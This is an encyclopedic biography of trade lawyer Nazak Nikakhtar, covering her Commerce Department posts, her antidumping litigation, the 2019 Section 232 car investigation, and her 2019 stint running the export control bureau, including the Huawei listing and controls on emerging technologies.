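# Nazak Nikakhtar: trade lawyer and former US Commerce Department official

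## Education, first government jobs and trade-law practice, 2002 to 2017

Nazak Nikakhtar is an American trade and national security lawyer who served as Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Analysis from 2018 to 2021. For about six months in 2019 she also ran the Commerce Department's export control bureau, without Senate confirmation to that post. Her career has covered both extra duties on imports and limits on the technology that American firms may sell abroad, two tools that Washington has used against Chinese competition. She has worked on import cases both as a government official and as a lawyer for the industries that bring them.

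Her main posts are these:

- December 2002 to March 2003: analyst, Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce Department
- March 2003 to September 2007: trade analyst, then special assistant, International Trade Administration (ITA), Commerce Department
- September 2007 to July 2011: associate, Stewart and Stewart
- July 2011 to August 2015: associate, then counsel, Akin Gump Strauss Hauer & Feld
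- From August 2015 until her return to government: partner, Cassidy Levy Kent
- 2018 to 2021: Assistant Secretary for Industry and Analysis, with the 2019 period at BIS
- Since February 2021: partner, Wiley Rein

The dates up to 2017 come from the résumé in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 115-643*, the record of her first confirmation hearing.

### Two agencies and two kinds of rule

ITA promotes American industry and trade and investigates unfair imports. Companies that come to it usually want help against foreign rivals at home or in reaching customers abroad. BIS licenses and restricts exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Its officials often have to refuse American companies permission to make a sale.

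A trade remedy is an extra import duty that a country imposes after finding that imports were unfairly priced or subsidised and harmed a domestic industry. An antidumping duty applies to goods sold for export below their "normal value", a benchmark price. A countervailing duty applies to goods that benefit from a foreign government's subsidy. Goods subject to either duty may still enter the country, but the importer pays more for them.

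An export control is a rule that forbids sending an item or technology abroad, or requires a licence for it. Officials have to judge what a foreign buyer might do with the item, because a machine tool that cuts parts for airliners may also cut parts for missiles. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign parties that may not receive US items without a licence. A licensing decision may rest on intelligence that the exporter never sees, whereas lawyers in an antidumping case argue over company accounts and import statistics.

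### Education and the first Commerce posts

Nikakhtar earned a bachelor's degree in French literature from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1999, and a law degree and a master's in economics from Syracuse University in 2002. She was editor-in-chief of the *Syracuse Journal of International Law and Commerce* and a research assistant to Robin Paul Malloy, a professor of law and economics. She joined the Maryland bar in 2006 and the District of Columbia bar in 2010.

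Nikakhtar told the Senate Commerce Committee in *Prepared Statement of Nazakhtar (“Nazak”) Nikakhtar* (2017) that she came to the United States with her family as a child, admired the country's industries and wanted to take part in their growth. She said she studied law and economics for that reason, then went to Washington hoping for a government job.

Her first government job, at BIS, lasted about three months. She did statistical work for the government's first official survey of the American biotechnology industry, which Commerce published in October 2003. Her later official biography, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Nazak Nikakhtar*, describes this work more broadly as analysis for "defense industrial base surveys". Both descriptions are of industry research, and her résumé lists no export licensing work from that period.

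In March 2003 she moved to ITA's Import Administration, the division that then ran antidumping and countervailing duty cases. She investigated imports of farm and factory goods, carried out the periodic reviews that reset duties, and reworked decisions that courts had sent back. From August 2004 she worked in the office for China and other non-market economies, as special assistant to its senior enforcement coordinator. Her current firm's announcement, *Hon. Nazak Nikakhtar, Senior Commerce Department Official, Joins Wiley* (2021), calls the post "Senior Advisor". According to the résumé in the U.S. Senate record, she supervised more than 70 trade disputes there, audited large foreign companies and took part in trade negotiations with foreign governments, including China's. Commerce gave her two silver medals and a bronze for her work in these years.

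### How an antidumping case works

A case normally begins when an American industry files a petition with both Commerce and the US International Trade Commission, an independent agency. Commerce works out whether the foreign producers are selling below normal value, and by how much. The Commission decides whether the imports injure the American industry. If both answer yes, Commerce issues an antidumping order, and importers start paying deposits at the rate it calculated. Each year the parties may ask Commerce to review actual sales and reset the rates, and every five years the two agencies decide whether the order should continue. A losing party can challenge the result in the US Court of International Trade, where a judge decides whether Commerce followed the law and had substantial evidence for its findings.

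For a producer in a market economy, normal value is usually the price the producer charges at home. Commerce does not rely on home prices in countries it classes as non-market economies, such as China and Vietnam. Under its non-market economy method, officials list the quantities of everything that goes into the product (materials, labour, energy) and value them at prices from a "surrogate" country with a market economy. They then add amounts for general expenses and profit. By statute, Commerce must choose, as far as possible, a surrogate that is at a comparable level of economic development and is a significant producer of comparable goods.

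Suppose a factory in a non-market economy uses inputs that would cost $10 at surrogate-country prices. Commerce adds 20%, or $2, for overhead and profit, which gives a normal value of $12. If the factory sells to an American importer for $9, the dumping margin is the $3 gap divided by the $9 export price, or 33%. If Commerce had instead picked a cheaper surrogate, where the same inputs cost $7.50, normal value would be $9 after adding 20%, and the margin would be zero even though the factory had changed nothing.

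This sensitivity is the basis of the main economic objection to the method. A producer may have low costs because it is efficient or because its region suits the product, and using another country's prices removes that advantage. The margin may then reflect a difference between two countries' costs rather than underselling. Exporters also complain that they cannot set prices that avoid dumping when they cannot predict which surrogate Commerce will choose.

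Defenders reply that the factory's own books are no more reliable. Where the state steers the price of land, credit, power or labour, recorded costs can be low because the government has held them down, and a calculation based on them would treat that support as efficiency. A market price from a country of similar income is then the nearest available substitute. This is a good reason not to take recorded costs at face value, but it does much less to justify the choice of any particular surrogate, which is what most of the litigation is about.

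### Private practice

Nikakhtar left government in September 2007 for Stewart and Stewart, a Washington firm where she represented American industries and labour unions. From 2011 she worked at Akin Gump, where her clients also included foreign governments and companies. In August 2015 she became a partner at Cassidy Levy Kent, a small Washington firm that specialises in trade remedies, customs and trade policy, according to Chambers' *Cassidy Levy Kent*. Her résumé lists seventeen products she had worked on, including catfish, shrimp, steel pipe, ball bearings, washing machines, power transformers and urea.

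According to her résumé, she also worked on export controls, advising clients on compliance at Stewart and Stewart and helping them with investigations and compliance programmes at Akin Gump. The extent of this experience came into question in 2019, when the president nominated her to head BIS. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Nominations of Thomas Peter Feddo, Nazak Nikakhtar, Ian Paul Steff, Michelle Bowman* (2019), she said she had been "a trade and export control lawyer". Senator Sherrod Brown, the committee's senior Democrat, credited her with extensive experience in international trade but "more limited experience" in national security and export controls. Her 2017 statement had described the same years as work for industries in trade remedy disputes, which is closer to the balance of work on her résumé.

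Nikakhtar's work for Catfish Farmers of America is particularly well documented in court records. The association of growers and processors has fought for years over a 2003 antidumping order on frozen fish fillets from Vietnam. She was among its Akin Gump lawyers in *Catfish Farmers of America v. U.S* (Musgrave, 2013) and was representing it from Cassidy Levy Kent by the time of *An Giang Fisheries Import and Export Joint Stock Company v. United States* (Kelly, 2015). In the two larger rulings that follow, the association was a defendant-intervenor, a private party that joins the government in defending Commerce's decision. Ransdell and Beline, in *The Role of Defendant-Intervenors Before the U.S. Court of International Trade*, note that such a party often has more at stake than the government.

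The first ruling concerned fillets imported between August 2010 and July 2011. Commerce had six possible surrogates for Vietnam. It chose Bangladesh in its preliminary decision and switched to Indonesia in the final one, largely because of the data on whole live fish, which make up most of a fillet's cost. Indonesian price data that the catfish farmers supplied after the preliminary decision played an important part in the switch. Nikakhtar argued the case for the farmers in court. Judge Kelly (2015), in *Vinh Hoan Corporation, et al. v. United States*, held that the choice of Indonesia was contrary to law and lacked substantial evidence, and sent it back to Commerce. Income per head was $1,100 in Vietnam, $640 in Bangladesh and $2,580 in Indonesia, and Commerce had treated all the countries on its list as equally comparable.

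Kelly did agree with the catfish farmers that Commerce had failed to justify its refusal to adjust the normal value of one large exporter, Vinh Hoan. After reconsidering, Commerce kept Indonesia as the surrogate, and the court accepted this in 2016, according to MLex's *CIT sustains most of Commerce remand results in frozen fish fillets* (2016).

The second ruling covered imports from August 2012 to July 2013. By then Indonesia had dropped off Commerce's list of comparable countries. Its income per head was $2,940, compared with $1,270 in Vietnam and $2,210 in the Philippines, the richest country still on the list. The catfish farmers submitted Indonesian figures anyway, and Commerce again chose Indonesia, saying that only its data met all the criteria for pricing whole live fish. The Vietnamese exporters objected that this reasoning would let any country count as comparable.

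Judge Kelly (2017), in *An Giang Fisheries Import and Export Joint Stock Company v. United States*, upheld the choice because Commerce had given specific reasons for preferring the Indonesian data. But the government's lawyer had told her that Commerce used "no set formula" for deciding when a country was comparable, and she wrote that such an opaque approach made it hard for the parties to predict the outcome and for the court to review it. She also sent back the prices Commerce had used for fish feed and its refusal to give one exporter a rate of its own. The refusal mattered because the duty was $0.97 a kilogram for exporters that had shown their independence from the Vietnamese government and $2.39 for those that had not.

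These rulings support the exporters' complaint about unpredictability, and the problem continued after them. In July 2023 the same court sent back Commerce's choice of surrogate in a later review of the same order, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Final Results of Redetermination Pursuant to Court Remand*. The earlier rulings do not settle the economic argument, because Kelly was deciding whether Commerce had given adequate reasons under a statute that requires the method.

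A second documented case involved hydrofluorocarbons, the gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. A coalition that included Honeywell, Chemours and a machinists' union lodge filed a petition against Chinese imports in June 2015, shortly before Nikakhtar joined Cassidy Levy Kent. A U.S. International Trade Commission witness list for the June 2016 hearing includes her as one of three lawyers for the American producers. *HFC Blends From China, Not Components, Injure U.S. Industry, Says ITC* (ACHR News, 2016) reported that the commission found injury from ready-made blends but not from the separate gases that go into them. According to Cooling Post's *Manufacturers appeal antidumping decision*, duties on the blends ranged from 101.82% to 216.37%, and the coalition appealed the exclusion of the components. In a later five-year review, the commission found that ending the duties on blends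 would probably injure the U.S. industry again.

### Teaching, advocacy and the 2017 hearing

From January 2009 to May 2011, Nikakhtar taught a course at Georgetown University Law Center on negotiations and dispute settlement at the World Trade Organization. Her students already held law degrees and were studying for a master's.

From October 2016 she served unpaid on the executive committee of the Committee to Support U.S. Trade Laws and co-chaired its lawyers' group. The organisation represents manufacturers and farm producers that bring trade remedy cases. In the spring of 2017 she met officials of the US Trade Representative's office and the chief trade counsel for the Democrats on the House Ways and Means Committee. She proposed changes to the trade remedy statute and Commerce's regulations to strengthen enforcement. She resigned on 30 September 2017, and President Trump nominated her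 as assistant secretary two days later. The new post was in ITA, but not in the division that decides antidumping cases.

Senator Roger Wicker of Mississippi introduced her at the hearing on 1 November. He said that she had no home in the state but was well regarded there for her work on imported food. In her written answers in the U.S. Senate record, she said that she had saved hundreds of thousands of American jobs, but she did not show how she calculated the figure.

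In her testimony, Nikakhtar traced her views to the audits of foreign firms she had carried out for ITA. She told the senators that she had seen companies sell at less than fair value to gain market share, and that an official of one had admitted that underselling was in essence "tuition", worth paying to eventually dominate the American market. She concluded that the United States had to enforce its trade laws strongly.

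She named neither the company nor the country, so outsiders cannot check the story. It describes predatory pricing, which is profitable only if the firm can later raise its prices far enough and for long enough to recover its losses. In an antidumping case, Commerce compares two prices and does not have to prove any such plan. If the exporter is in a non-market economy, Commerce calculates one of those prices from another country's costs. Many of the margins her office calculated would therefore have been the same whether or not the exporter was paying "tuition".

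## Assistant Secretary for Industry and Analysis, 2018 to 2021

Nikakhtar told the Senate Commerce Committee in 2017 that her goal in the post would be to make American companies the most competitive in the world. She wanted to open more foreign markets to them, bring jobs back from abroad and revive employment in the most depressed regions. She proposed to examine industries "one by one" to find what held each back. The Senate confirmed her on 19 March 2018, according to her biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission.

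Industry and Analysis is a division of ITA. Its staff study manufacturing, services, e-commerce, data privacy and emerging technologies. Its head advises the Secretary of Commerce on the competitiveness of American firms and is the department's main contact for companies and trade associations. Unlike the ITA division where Nikakhtar had worked on import duties, the office mostly produced analysis and advice, and other officials made the decisions. The post also made her the department's lead on CFIUS.

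### Reviewing foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for national security risk. Companies usually notify the committee before they complete a deal. The committee has 45 days to review the deal and can investigate for another 45 if it still has concerns. It may clear the deal, negotiate conditions (such as keeping the foreign owner away from certain data) or refer it to the President, who has 15 days to decide. Only the President can block a deal. The committee can also review deals that companies did not report, even after they have closed.

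Thomas Feddo, the Treasury official then nominated to lead this work, described the test at the Senate Banking Committee hearing of 5 June 2019. Officials consider the threat from the investor, meaning its intent and capacity to exploit a weakness, and the vulnerability of the American business. A buyer with ties to a hostile military might therefore be allowed to own a furniture maker but not a radar company.

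Congress expanded the committee's authority in 2018 with the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, or FIRRMA. Until then the committee could review only deals that gave a foreigner control of an American business. FIRRMA allowed it to review some smaller stakes in companies that hold critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and some purchases of property near military sites. It also required notification of certain deals, including some in which a foreign government has a substantial interest.

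Some technology transfers still fell outside the committee's powers. Senator Doug Jones, an Alabama Democrat, asked Feddo about a 2018 joint venture between a Chinese steel company and an American maker of specialised stainless steel. Jones suspected the Chinese partner wanted manufacturing know-how. Feddo would not discuss the case, but said the committee could examine a joint venture involving an American business. He said export controls were the better tool where the American partner contributed no US business to it.

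Nikakhtar played "a key role" in implementing FIRRMA and analysed trends in foreign investment for Congress, according to *Hon. Nazak Nikakhtar, Senior Commerce Department Official, Joins Wiley*. The committee keeps its deliberations confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions she influenced.

### Section 232 and the car investigation

Her work on imported cars left a much fuller public record. Section 232 is the part of a 1962 trade law that lets the President restrict imports found to threaten national security. Commerce investigates, consults the Defense Department and must report within 270 days. If Commerce finds a threat, the President has 90 days to accept or reject the finding and choose a response. If he chooses to negotiate and reaches no agreement within 180 days, he may take other action.

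This gives the government more freedom than an antidumping case. Commerce does not have to show that anyone priced unfairly, and no independent commission decides whether the imports caused harm. The law does not define "national security", and it requires officials to consider how foreign competition affects the welfare of individual industries.

Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross opened the car investigation on 23 May 2018. His department received 2,356 written comments, heard 44 witnesses and surveyed makers of cars and armoured vehicles. On 17 February 2019, the last day the law allowed, Ross sent President Trump the department's report, *The Effect of Imports of Automobiles and Automobile Parts* (2019), which found that imports threatened national security. In May, Trump accepted the finding and ordered talks with the European Union and Japan in a proclamation published in the Federal Register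 as *Adjusting Imports of Automobiles and Automobile Parts Into the United States* (2019).

Nikakhtar had to defend the report at the June hearing on her nomination to a second post, head of BIS. The finding was formally Ross's, but Senator Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, said she had "played a lead role" in the investigation, and she did not dispute it.

She argued that imports had taken market share from American-owned carmakers and that closed markets abroad kept those companies from making up the lost sales. As a result, she said, they had less money for research, and the military would lose innovations that it adapts from civilian vehicles.

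### The senators' questions

Toomey first asked about the meaning of "American-owned", and Nikakhtar confirmed that the term covered only General Motors, Ford and Tesla. Toomey said that foreign-headquartered companies had invested hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States and hired hundreds of thousands of workers. She replied that their contributions were significant "without question", but that the American companies had lost sales at home and could not replace those sales abroad.

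The definition strongly affects the figures. According to Trump's 2019 proclamation, American-owned producers made and sold 10.5 million vehicles in the United States in 1985, or 67% of the market, and 3.7 million in 2017, or 22%. Imports rose from 4.6 million to 8.3 million over the same period. Imports alone cannot explain the decline, because American-owned output for the home market fell by 6.8 million vehicles while imports grew by only 3.7 million and the market expanded slightly.

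Much of the remainder went to foreign-owned factories inside the country, which increased from 3 to 22 over the period. Some of this shift was a reclassification, because Commerce stopped counting Chrysler as American-owned when it merged with Germany's Daimler in 1998, though its American plants kept building cars. A tariff on imports does not directly recover sales lost to foreign-brand cars built in the United States, such as Toyotas made in Kentucky.

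Discussing closed markets, Nikakhtar told Toomey that less than 1% of the cars sold in Japan came from the United States. Commerce also calculated that the American-owned share of the world market fell from 36% in 1995, a figure that includes Chrysler, to 12% in 2017, while the Japanese and European shares barely moved. The European Union's 10% tariff on cars is a clear barrier. Japan charges no tariff on cars, so the complaint there is about technical standards, dealer networks and other obstacles. Low sales could reflect those obstacles, Japanese buyers' preferences or both. Jones said he did not know how many American cars Japan would have to buy before the national security threat went away.

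Toomey then turned to research, on which GM, Ford and Tesla had spent a combined $17 billion in 2017, which he called a record. He asked how much the Defense Department had said it needed, if that was too little. Nikakhtar answered that the department "did not provide us a number". Commerce had looked at the shrinking American share of research compared with Europe and Japan, and Ross had judged that spending needed to increase. She also said much of the analysis had included the work of technology companies such as Google, Apple and Uber, which Toomey had asked about.

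This was the weakest step in the argument, because a company's share of world research can fall while its own spending rises, and a falling share does not show how much research the military needs. Some of Commerce's own figures also count against it. American-owned carmakers had 12% of the world market but accounted for 20% of vehicle producers' research spending worldwide. If the two figures are comparable, these carmakers spent about 1.7 times the industry average per vehicle. The share of the world's automotive research done in the United States fell only from 29% in 2007 to 27% in 2015.

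The case was stronger for parts, where American-owned companies accounted for 7% of world research spending. None of the ten suppliers that spent the most on research was headquartered in the United States.

Commerce's last claim was that the armed forces buy too few vehicles to support an industry by themselves, and so depend on technology that civilian sales have paid for. For example, the Army had tested a hydrogen fuel-cell truck developed with GM. Commerce added that foreign-owned companies might refuse to share their research during a war, and tended to do their most sensitive work in their home countries.

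But the armed forces already relied on such companies. Commerce listed eleven commercial suppliers of transmissions and transmission parts that supported defence work, and ten were affiliates of foreign companies. A foreign-owned supplier had also won a competition to provide transmissions for the next version of the Army's Bradley fighting vehicle. Commerce took this as a reason to help American-owned firms compete, but it is also evidence that the Army did not regard foreign ownership as disqualifying.

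Jones said that the tariffs put 60,000 jobs in Alabama at risk, and asked whether Commerce had consulted the Defense Department about the security implications at all. Nikakhtar said that the two departments had worked "hand in glove" for months, and that her earlier answer had been only about the amount of research spending. Jones then asked whether Defense believed that Volkswagens, Mercedes-Benzes and Toyotas were a threat. She replied that the Secretary of Defense had written to Ross about the importance of the commercial car sector and its innovations.

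That answer did not amount to agreement. In the passage that Commerce quoted from the letter, Secretary James Mattis endorsed "a healthy U.S. automotive sector" and American leadership in technologies such as autonomous systems, but he did not mention imports or the nationality of a carmaker's owners.

Jones said it sounded to him as if someone had wanted leverage to win market share and had looked for a national security reason to get it. Nikakhtar denied this, saying that the drafters had not considered trade leverage and had used public data that confidential survey responses corroborated.

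Her denial covers how the finding was drafted, which outsiders cannot examine. The finished finding clearly served as leverage. The first option Ross gave the President was to negotiate, with further action available if the talks failed, and Trump had chosen it less than three weeks before the hearing. But Section 232 itself provides for negotiation, so the recommendation does not prove that officials reached their conclusion to gain leverage.

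### Publication and the tariffs of 2025

Both senators complained that they could not judge the report, or her part in it, without reading it. Nikakhtar agreed that the law required publication but said the President could decide when. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation that opposed the tariffs, later confirmed that the statute requires publication but sets no deadline.

Congress responded by requiring the government to publish the report by January 2020. The White House still withheld it, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret Trump Admin Report Calling for Huge Tariffs on Foreign Cars Released*. Shepardson's *U.S. releases confidential Trump report on foreign auto threat* reports that the secrecy also led to a lawsuit. After the change of administration, Toomey and Senator Mike Crapo asked Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to release this and four other Section 232 reports,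 according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Toomey and Crapo Call on Commerce Dept. to Release Series of Reports* (2021). The Commerce Department posted the car report online on 6 July 2021, more than two years after the hearing.

Readers could now see all three of Ross's options: negotiation, tariffs of up to 25% on cars and certain parts, or tariffs of up to 35% on sport utility and crossover vehicles. Toomey called the justification "entirely unfounded". Before release, officials had removed confidential business information, including survey figures on how much carmakers spent on research in the United States. The evidence Nikakhtar had cited as corroboration is therefore still largely hidden.

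The investigation that Nikakhtar had helped to lead became part of the legal basis for new tariffs in 2025, four years after she left government. On 26 March, Trump, now back in office, ordered a 25% tariff on imported cars from 3 April and on certain parts by 3 May. His proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Automobiles and Automobile Parts Into the United States* (Federal Register, 2025), relied on the February 2019 report and newer information from the Commerce Secretary. Trump said that the talks he had ordered in 2019 had produced no agreements of the kind the law envisaged. He also cited foreign subsidies and supply shortages since the pandemic. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke noted in *New Section 232 Tariffs on Automobiles and Automotive Parts* (2025) that he avoided a new investigation by reviving the 2019 finding.

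Those tariffs were still in force in September 2026, with many exceptions. The general rate was 25%, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump's Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps*. The rate was 15% for cars from Japan, South Korea and the European Union, and 10% for British vehicles within a quota of 100,000. For cars that met the terms of the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, the duty applied only to the portion made outside the United States.

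In August 2026, Trump said that tariffs on Canadian cars would rise to 50% on 1 January 2027, according to CBS News' *Trump announces 50% tariffs on Canadian auto and steel imports* (2026). The threat was still pending in late October, when a Honda executive warned that it could harm carmakers across North America, according to EconoTimes' *Honda Executive Says U.S. Auto Tariff Threat Could Disrupt North American Industry* (2026).

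This pattern of rates fits the 2019 argument poorly. Japan and the European Union were the main examples of protected markets whose carmakers outspent American ones on research, yet their cars now face a tariff below the general rate. Canada has no carmaker of its own. Commerce had also wanted to strengthen American parts suppliers, but disruption from the tariffs and Trump's reversal of policies that favoured electric vehicles have hurt that sector, which has some 930,000 US employees, according to Biers (2026) in *Trump tariffs a mixed bag for US auto industry*.

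### The 2020 supply-chain assessment

After her period at BIS in 2019, Nikakhtar worked more broadly on US dependence on critical foreign supplies. Her firm's announcement credits her with leading the government's "national security supply chain strategy" in 2020. She worked with other federal agencies to assess weak points in supply chains and developed recommendations for strengthening the industries on which national security depends.

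Wiley has also promoted this as the first whole-of-government effort of its kind, which is doubtful, at least without a narrower definition of "its kind". In July 2017, before she returned to government, Trump issued Executive Order 13806, which called for an assessment of American manufacturing, the defence industrial base and their supply chains. The Defense Department led the work, and an interagency task force published its report in September 2018.

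The 2020 project may have covered more industries or gone further in its recommendations, but the firm's announcement does not make that comparison or name any participating agency, published finding or measure that followed. The evidence that she led the project is her employer's description, which is much weaker than the report and sworn testimony that document her work on cars.

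## Running the export control bureau in 2019

Less than a year after the Senate confirmed her as Assistant Secretary, Nikakhtar also took charge of BIS, where she had begun her government career. The bureau's top post, Under Secretary for Industry and Security, had been vacant since Mira Ricardel resigned in April 2018. FreightWaves' *Trump nominates BIS undersecretary* dates Nikakhtar's start to early March 2019, while the government news site ExecutiveGov dates it to February. She told senators on 5 June that she had been there for three and a half months, which suggests she started around 20 February.

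President Trump nominated her for the post itself on 11 April, but the Senate never voted on the nomination. She gave up the duties on 29 August, after performing them for about six months, and returned to her work as Assistant Secretary.

The fullest record of her work and views at the bureau is the Senate Banking Committee's 5 June hearing and her written answers to six senators. The hearing covered six nominees for five agencies in about 90 minutes, and several Democrats complained that they had no time for proper questions. The written answers are therefore more informative, although all seven questions from Senator Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada were about tourism.

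### Performing the duties of a vacant office

In those answers, Nikakhtar described herself as "performing the nonexclusive duties and functions" of the Under Secretary. This role carries less authority than that of a confirmed or acting Under Secretary. A confirmed Under Secretary has all the powers of the office. An acting one may use the same powers for a limited time, including any that a statute or regulation reserves for that office alone. Someone performing the nonexclusive duties may do only the work that the Secretary of Commerce is free to delegate, and the Secretary keeps the rest.

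The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 probably barred her from serving as acting head. It generally lets an official act in a post for 210 days after it becomes vacant, and that period had ended before she arrived. A nomination allows acting service to resume, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that nominees generally cannot act in the office they are nominated for unless they were already its "first assistant", or chief deputy. Nikakhtar had come from a different agency, so that exception probably did not cover her.

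The difference probably had little effect on her daily work, because the law gives the main export control powers to the Secretary, who can delegate them. Many people ignored it, including Senator Mike Crapo, the committee's chairman, who called her "Acting Under Secretary" in his prepared statement. Some later biographies give her title as "Under Secretary", an office she never held, but the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Nazak Nikakhtar Bio* (2021) keeps the full wording. The bureau itself distinguished between the two positions. A staff list from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) names one person as Acting Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement and another as performing that office's non-exclusive duties.

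### Huawei and the Entity List

The bureau's best-known action in these months was adding Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, to the Entity List in May 2019. The US government had accused the company of stealing American technology and violating sanctions on Iran, according to Reuters' *Nominee to head U.S. export controls bureau gives up acting duties* (2019). Nikakhtar told senators that Huawei threatened national security and undermined American foreign policy interests.

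She explained in a written answer that BIS or another agency on the End-User Review Committee identifies a party acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, and a majority of the committee must approve adding it to the list. At the hearing Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called the Huawei listing "your measure". She accepted responsibility on the bureau's behalf, but neither of them said who had proposed it. The listing is firmly documented as an act of the administration, but her personal part in it is unclear.

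An American company that wants to supply a listed firm must apply to BIS, describing the item, the buyer and the intended use. BIS normally sends the application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If the departments disagree, the case goes to more senior committees and can reach the President. The government is supposed to resolve an application within 90 days, though some delays don't count toward the limit. Commerce started from a presumption that it would refuse applications to supply Huawei.

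Commerce also issued a temporary general licence, which let companies keep supporting existing Huawei networks and phones without applying case by case. Nikakhtar told Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, that the licence gave American companies time to adjust and that the bureau was still evaluating its scope.

Reuters reported that by the end of August, companies had submitted more than 130 applications to sell to Huawei and received no responses. Applications filed in May would have been waiting about 90 days or longer. Trump had promised Chinese President Xi Jinping in June that he would allow some sales. The delay could have come from caution at BIS, disagreement with other departments or a White House decision to wait for the trade talks. The bureau Nikakhtar ran failed to give exporters answers, but the available evidence does not show that she caused the failure.

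### A security measure or a bargaining chip

Senators from her hearing had worried about this mixture of security and trade, citing ZTE, another Chinese telecommunications company, which had broken US export control rules. In 2018 Commerce banned American firms from supplying ZTE, but Trump had the ban reversed. Van Hollen supported the Huawei listing but said that trading it away for a better tariff deal would destroy American credibility with other countries.

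Nikakhtar replied that "trade is not in my jurisdiction" and that her only focus was national security. This was a fair description of BIS, but she was still Assistant Secretary in ITA, Commerce's trade agency, as she noted in one of her written answers.

She defended the ZTE settlement in writing to Senator Brown. The company had paid a further $1 billion penalty, placed $400 million in escrow, and accepted a compliance coordinator chosen by and answerable to Commerce. Commerce had suspended the ban for ten years rather than cancelling it, so it could still use it. At the hearing she called ZTE "the most monitored company in the world".

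She then said that, as a general rule, when BIS acts on a law enforcement or security concern, the government should change that action only if the change addresses the concern. Warner asked whether Trump could properly lift the Huawei listing in exchange for minor trade concessions. She repeated the rule without answering yes or no, though taken literally, it would forbid such a deal.

The rule does not say who judges whether a concern has been dealt with, and the President had already intervened in the ZTE case. It also covers only changes to the listing, so Trump could keep his promise to Xi through licences that let Huawei buy American goods while it stayed on the list.

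Warner also asked whether she would support listing Hikvision and Dahua, two Chinese makers of surveillance cameras. She answered by describing the committee's procedure. Commerce listed both companies in October 2019, after she had left the bureau.

### Emerging technologies

BIS also had a larger and slower task under the Export Control Reform Act, which Trump signed in August 2018. Export controls traditionally cover listed items with known military uses. The Act required the government to look ahead and identify "emerging and foundational" technologies essential to national security, so that Commerce could control their export. Emerging technologies are still in development, while foundational ones may already be in wide use.

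In November 2018, before Nikakhtar arrived, BIS asked for comments on 14 broad categories of technology, including artificial intelligence, biotechnology, quantum sensing, robotics and hypersonics. She told Brown that businesses and researchers generally accepted that some of these technologies posed security risks, but stressed the possible damage to innovation and to American companies' competitiveness.

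A category such as artificial intelligence contains both weapons software and ordinary consumer products, so a rule covering all of it would require licences for a great deal of harmless trade. A narrower rule, covering one precise kind of program, may be easy to avoid with a slightly different program. Nikakhtar told Warner that adversaries were already avoiding hardware controls in a similar way, by buying less advanced items that the controls did not cover and using them to build the equivalent of a controlled item. She wanted rules specific enough for companies to follow but flexible enough to keep up with such methods, though she gave no example of wording that would do both.

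Her answers on China suggested a wide scope for controls. Warner asked which parts of Made in China 2025, Beijing's plan for ten priority industries, were missing from the 14 categories. She replied that many of the categories fell within the plan's industries, but that they did not cover every technology that might need control. She wrote that China's policy of civil-military integration encouraged "virtually the entire civilian sector" to enter the defence market, and that BIS now took this into account.

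If that description is right, even a Chinese buyer with a civilian business may pass what it learns to the armed forces. But the same reasoning could justify controls on almost any advanced product sold to China, so officials would still need to ask how much a particular sale would help the Chinese military and whether China could get the item elsewhere.

Nikakhtar told Brown that BIS was studying foreign sources of each technology and how well different controls would work. She wrote to Senator Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, that innovation depends on global competition and on revenue that companies can reinvest, and that US companies "cannot afford to take any step backwards".

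Progress on the rules was slow. In June she told Brown that BIS would publish its first notice on foundational technologies "in a few weeks", but it did not publish one until August 2020, a year after she left. Reuters reported that when she gave up the duties, companies were still waiting to learn which emerging technologies the new rules would cover.

### Working with allies

She proposed to solve the commercial problem by controlling technologies jointly with allied governments. Suppose an American firm and a Japanese firm make equally good sensors. If only the United States bans sales to a Chinese buyer, the American firm loses revenue and the buyer can still get sensors from the Japanese firm. If both governments ban the sale, the buyer has to find a worse product or develop its own.

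She told Moran that her plan was for allies to agree on which dual-use technologies were dangerous in an adversary's hands, apply similar licence requirements to them and share information about attempts to evade the rules. She hoped this would also create a secure area where the partners could trade and do research together.

She testified that she had already started an initiative with allies to coordinate controls and widen end-use checks, in which officials verify that a buyer is using an item as promised. She did not name the allies or report any agreement with them. She also said she was leading Commerce's effort to update its regulations under the 2018 Act. These two efforts are the clearest evidence of what she personally did at the bureau, though the evidence is her own account.

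The plan also did not settle whether the United States should act alone when an ally refuses to join. Nikakhtar wanted controls to be multilateral "to the maximum extent possible", but allies have their own exporters to protect and may not see China as the same kind of threat.

### The June hearing

In her opening statement, Nikakhtar explained the broader reasoning behind these policies by saying that national security no longer "begins and ends with military strength" but depends on economic strength and technological leadership. She argued that economic ties had emboldened some countries to undermine American security because they expected the threat of economic retaliation to deter an American response.

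The claim that a country's military power depends partly on its industries is reasonable, but it can support either refusing or allowing an export. Refusing a sale may preserve a technological lead, but revenue from the sale may pay for the research that maintains that lead. An official needs evidence about the particular product and market to decide.

Brown's doubt about Nikakhtar's experience was relevant because she would be administering new law on sensitive technology. Nikakhtar pointed to her compliance work in private practice. That work was useful experience of enforcement, but it less clearly prepared her to decide which technologies to control, something few trade lawyers would have had much practice doing.

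The sharpest exchange outside the car investigation was about gun exports. The administration planned to move export licensing for many firearms from the State Department to Commerce, and Senator David Perdue, a Georgia Republican, wanted this done quickly. He said small manufacturers were at a disadvantage and that about a quarter of the State Department's export licensing work involved products in one firearms category, such as the single-shot .22 rifles used at summer camps. Nikakhtar promised to make the change quickly once the White House finished its review.

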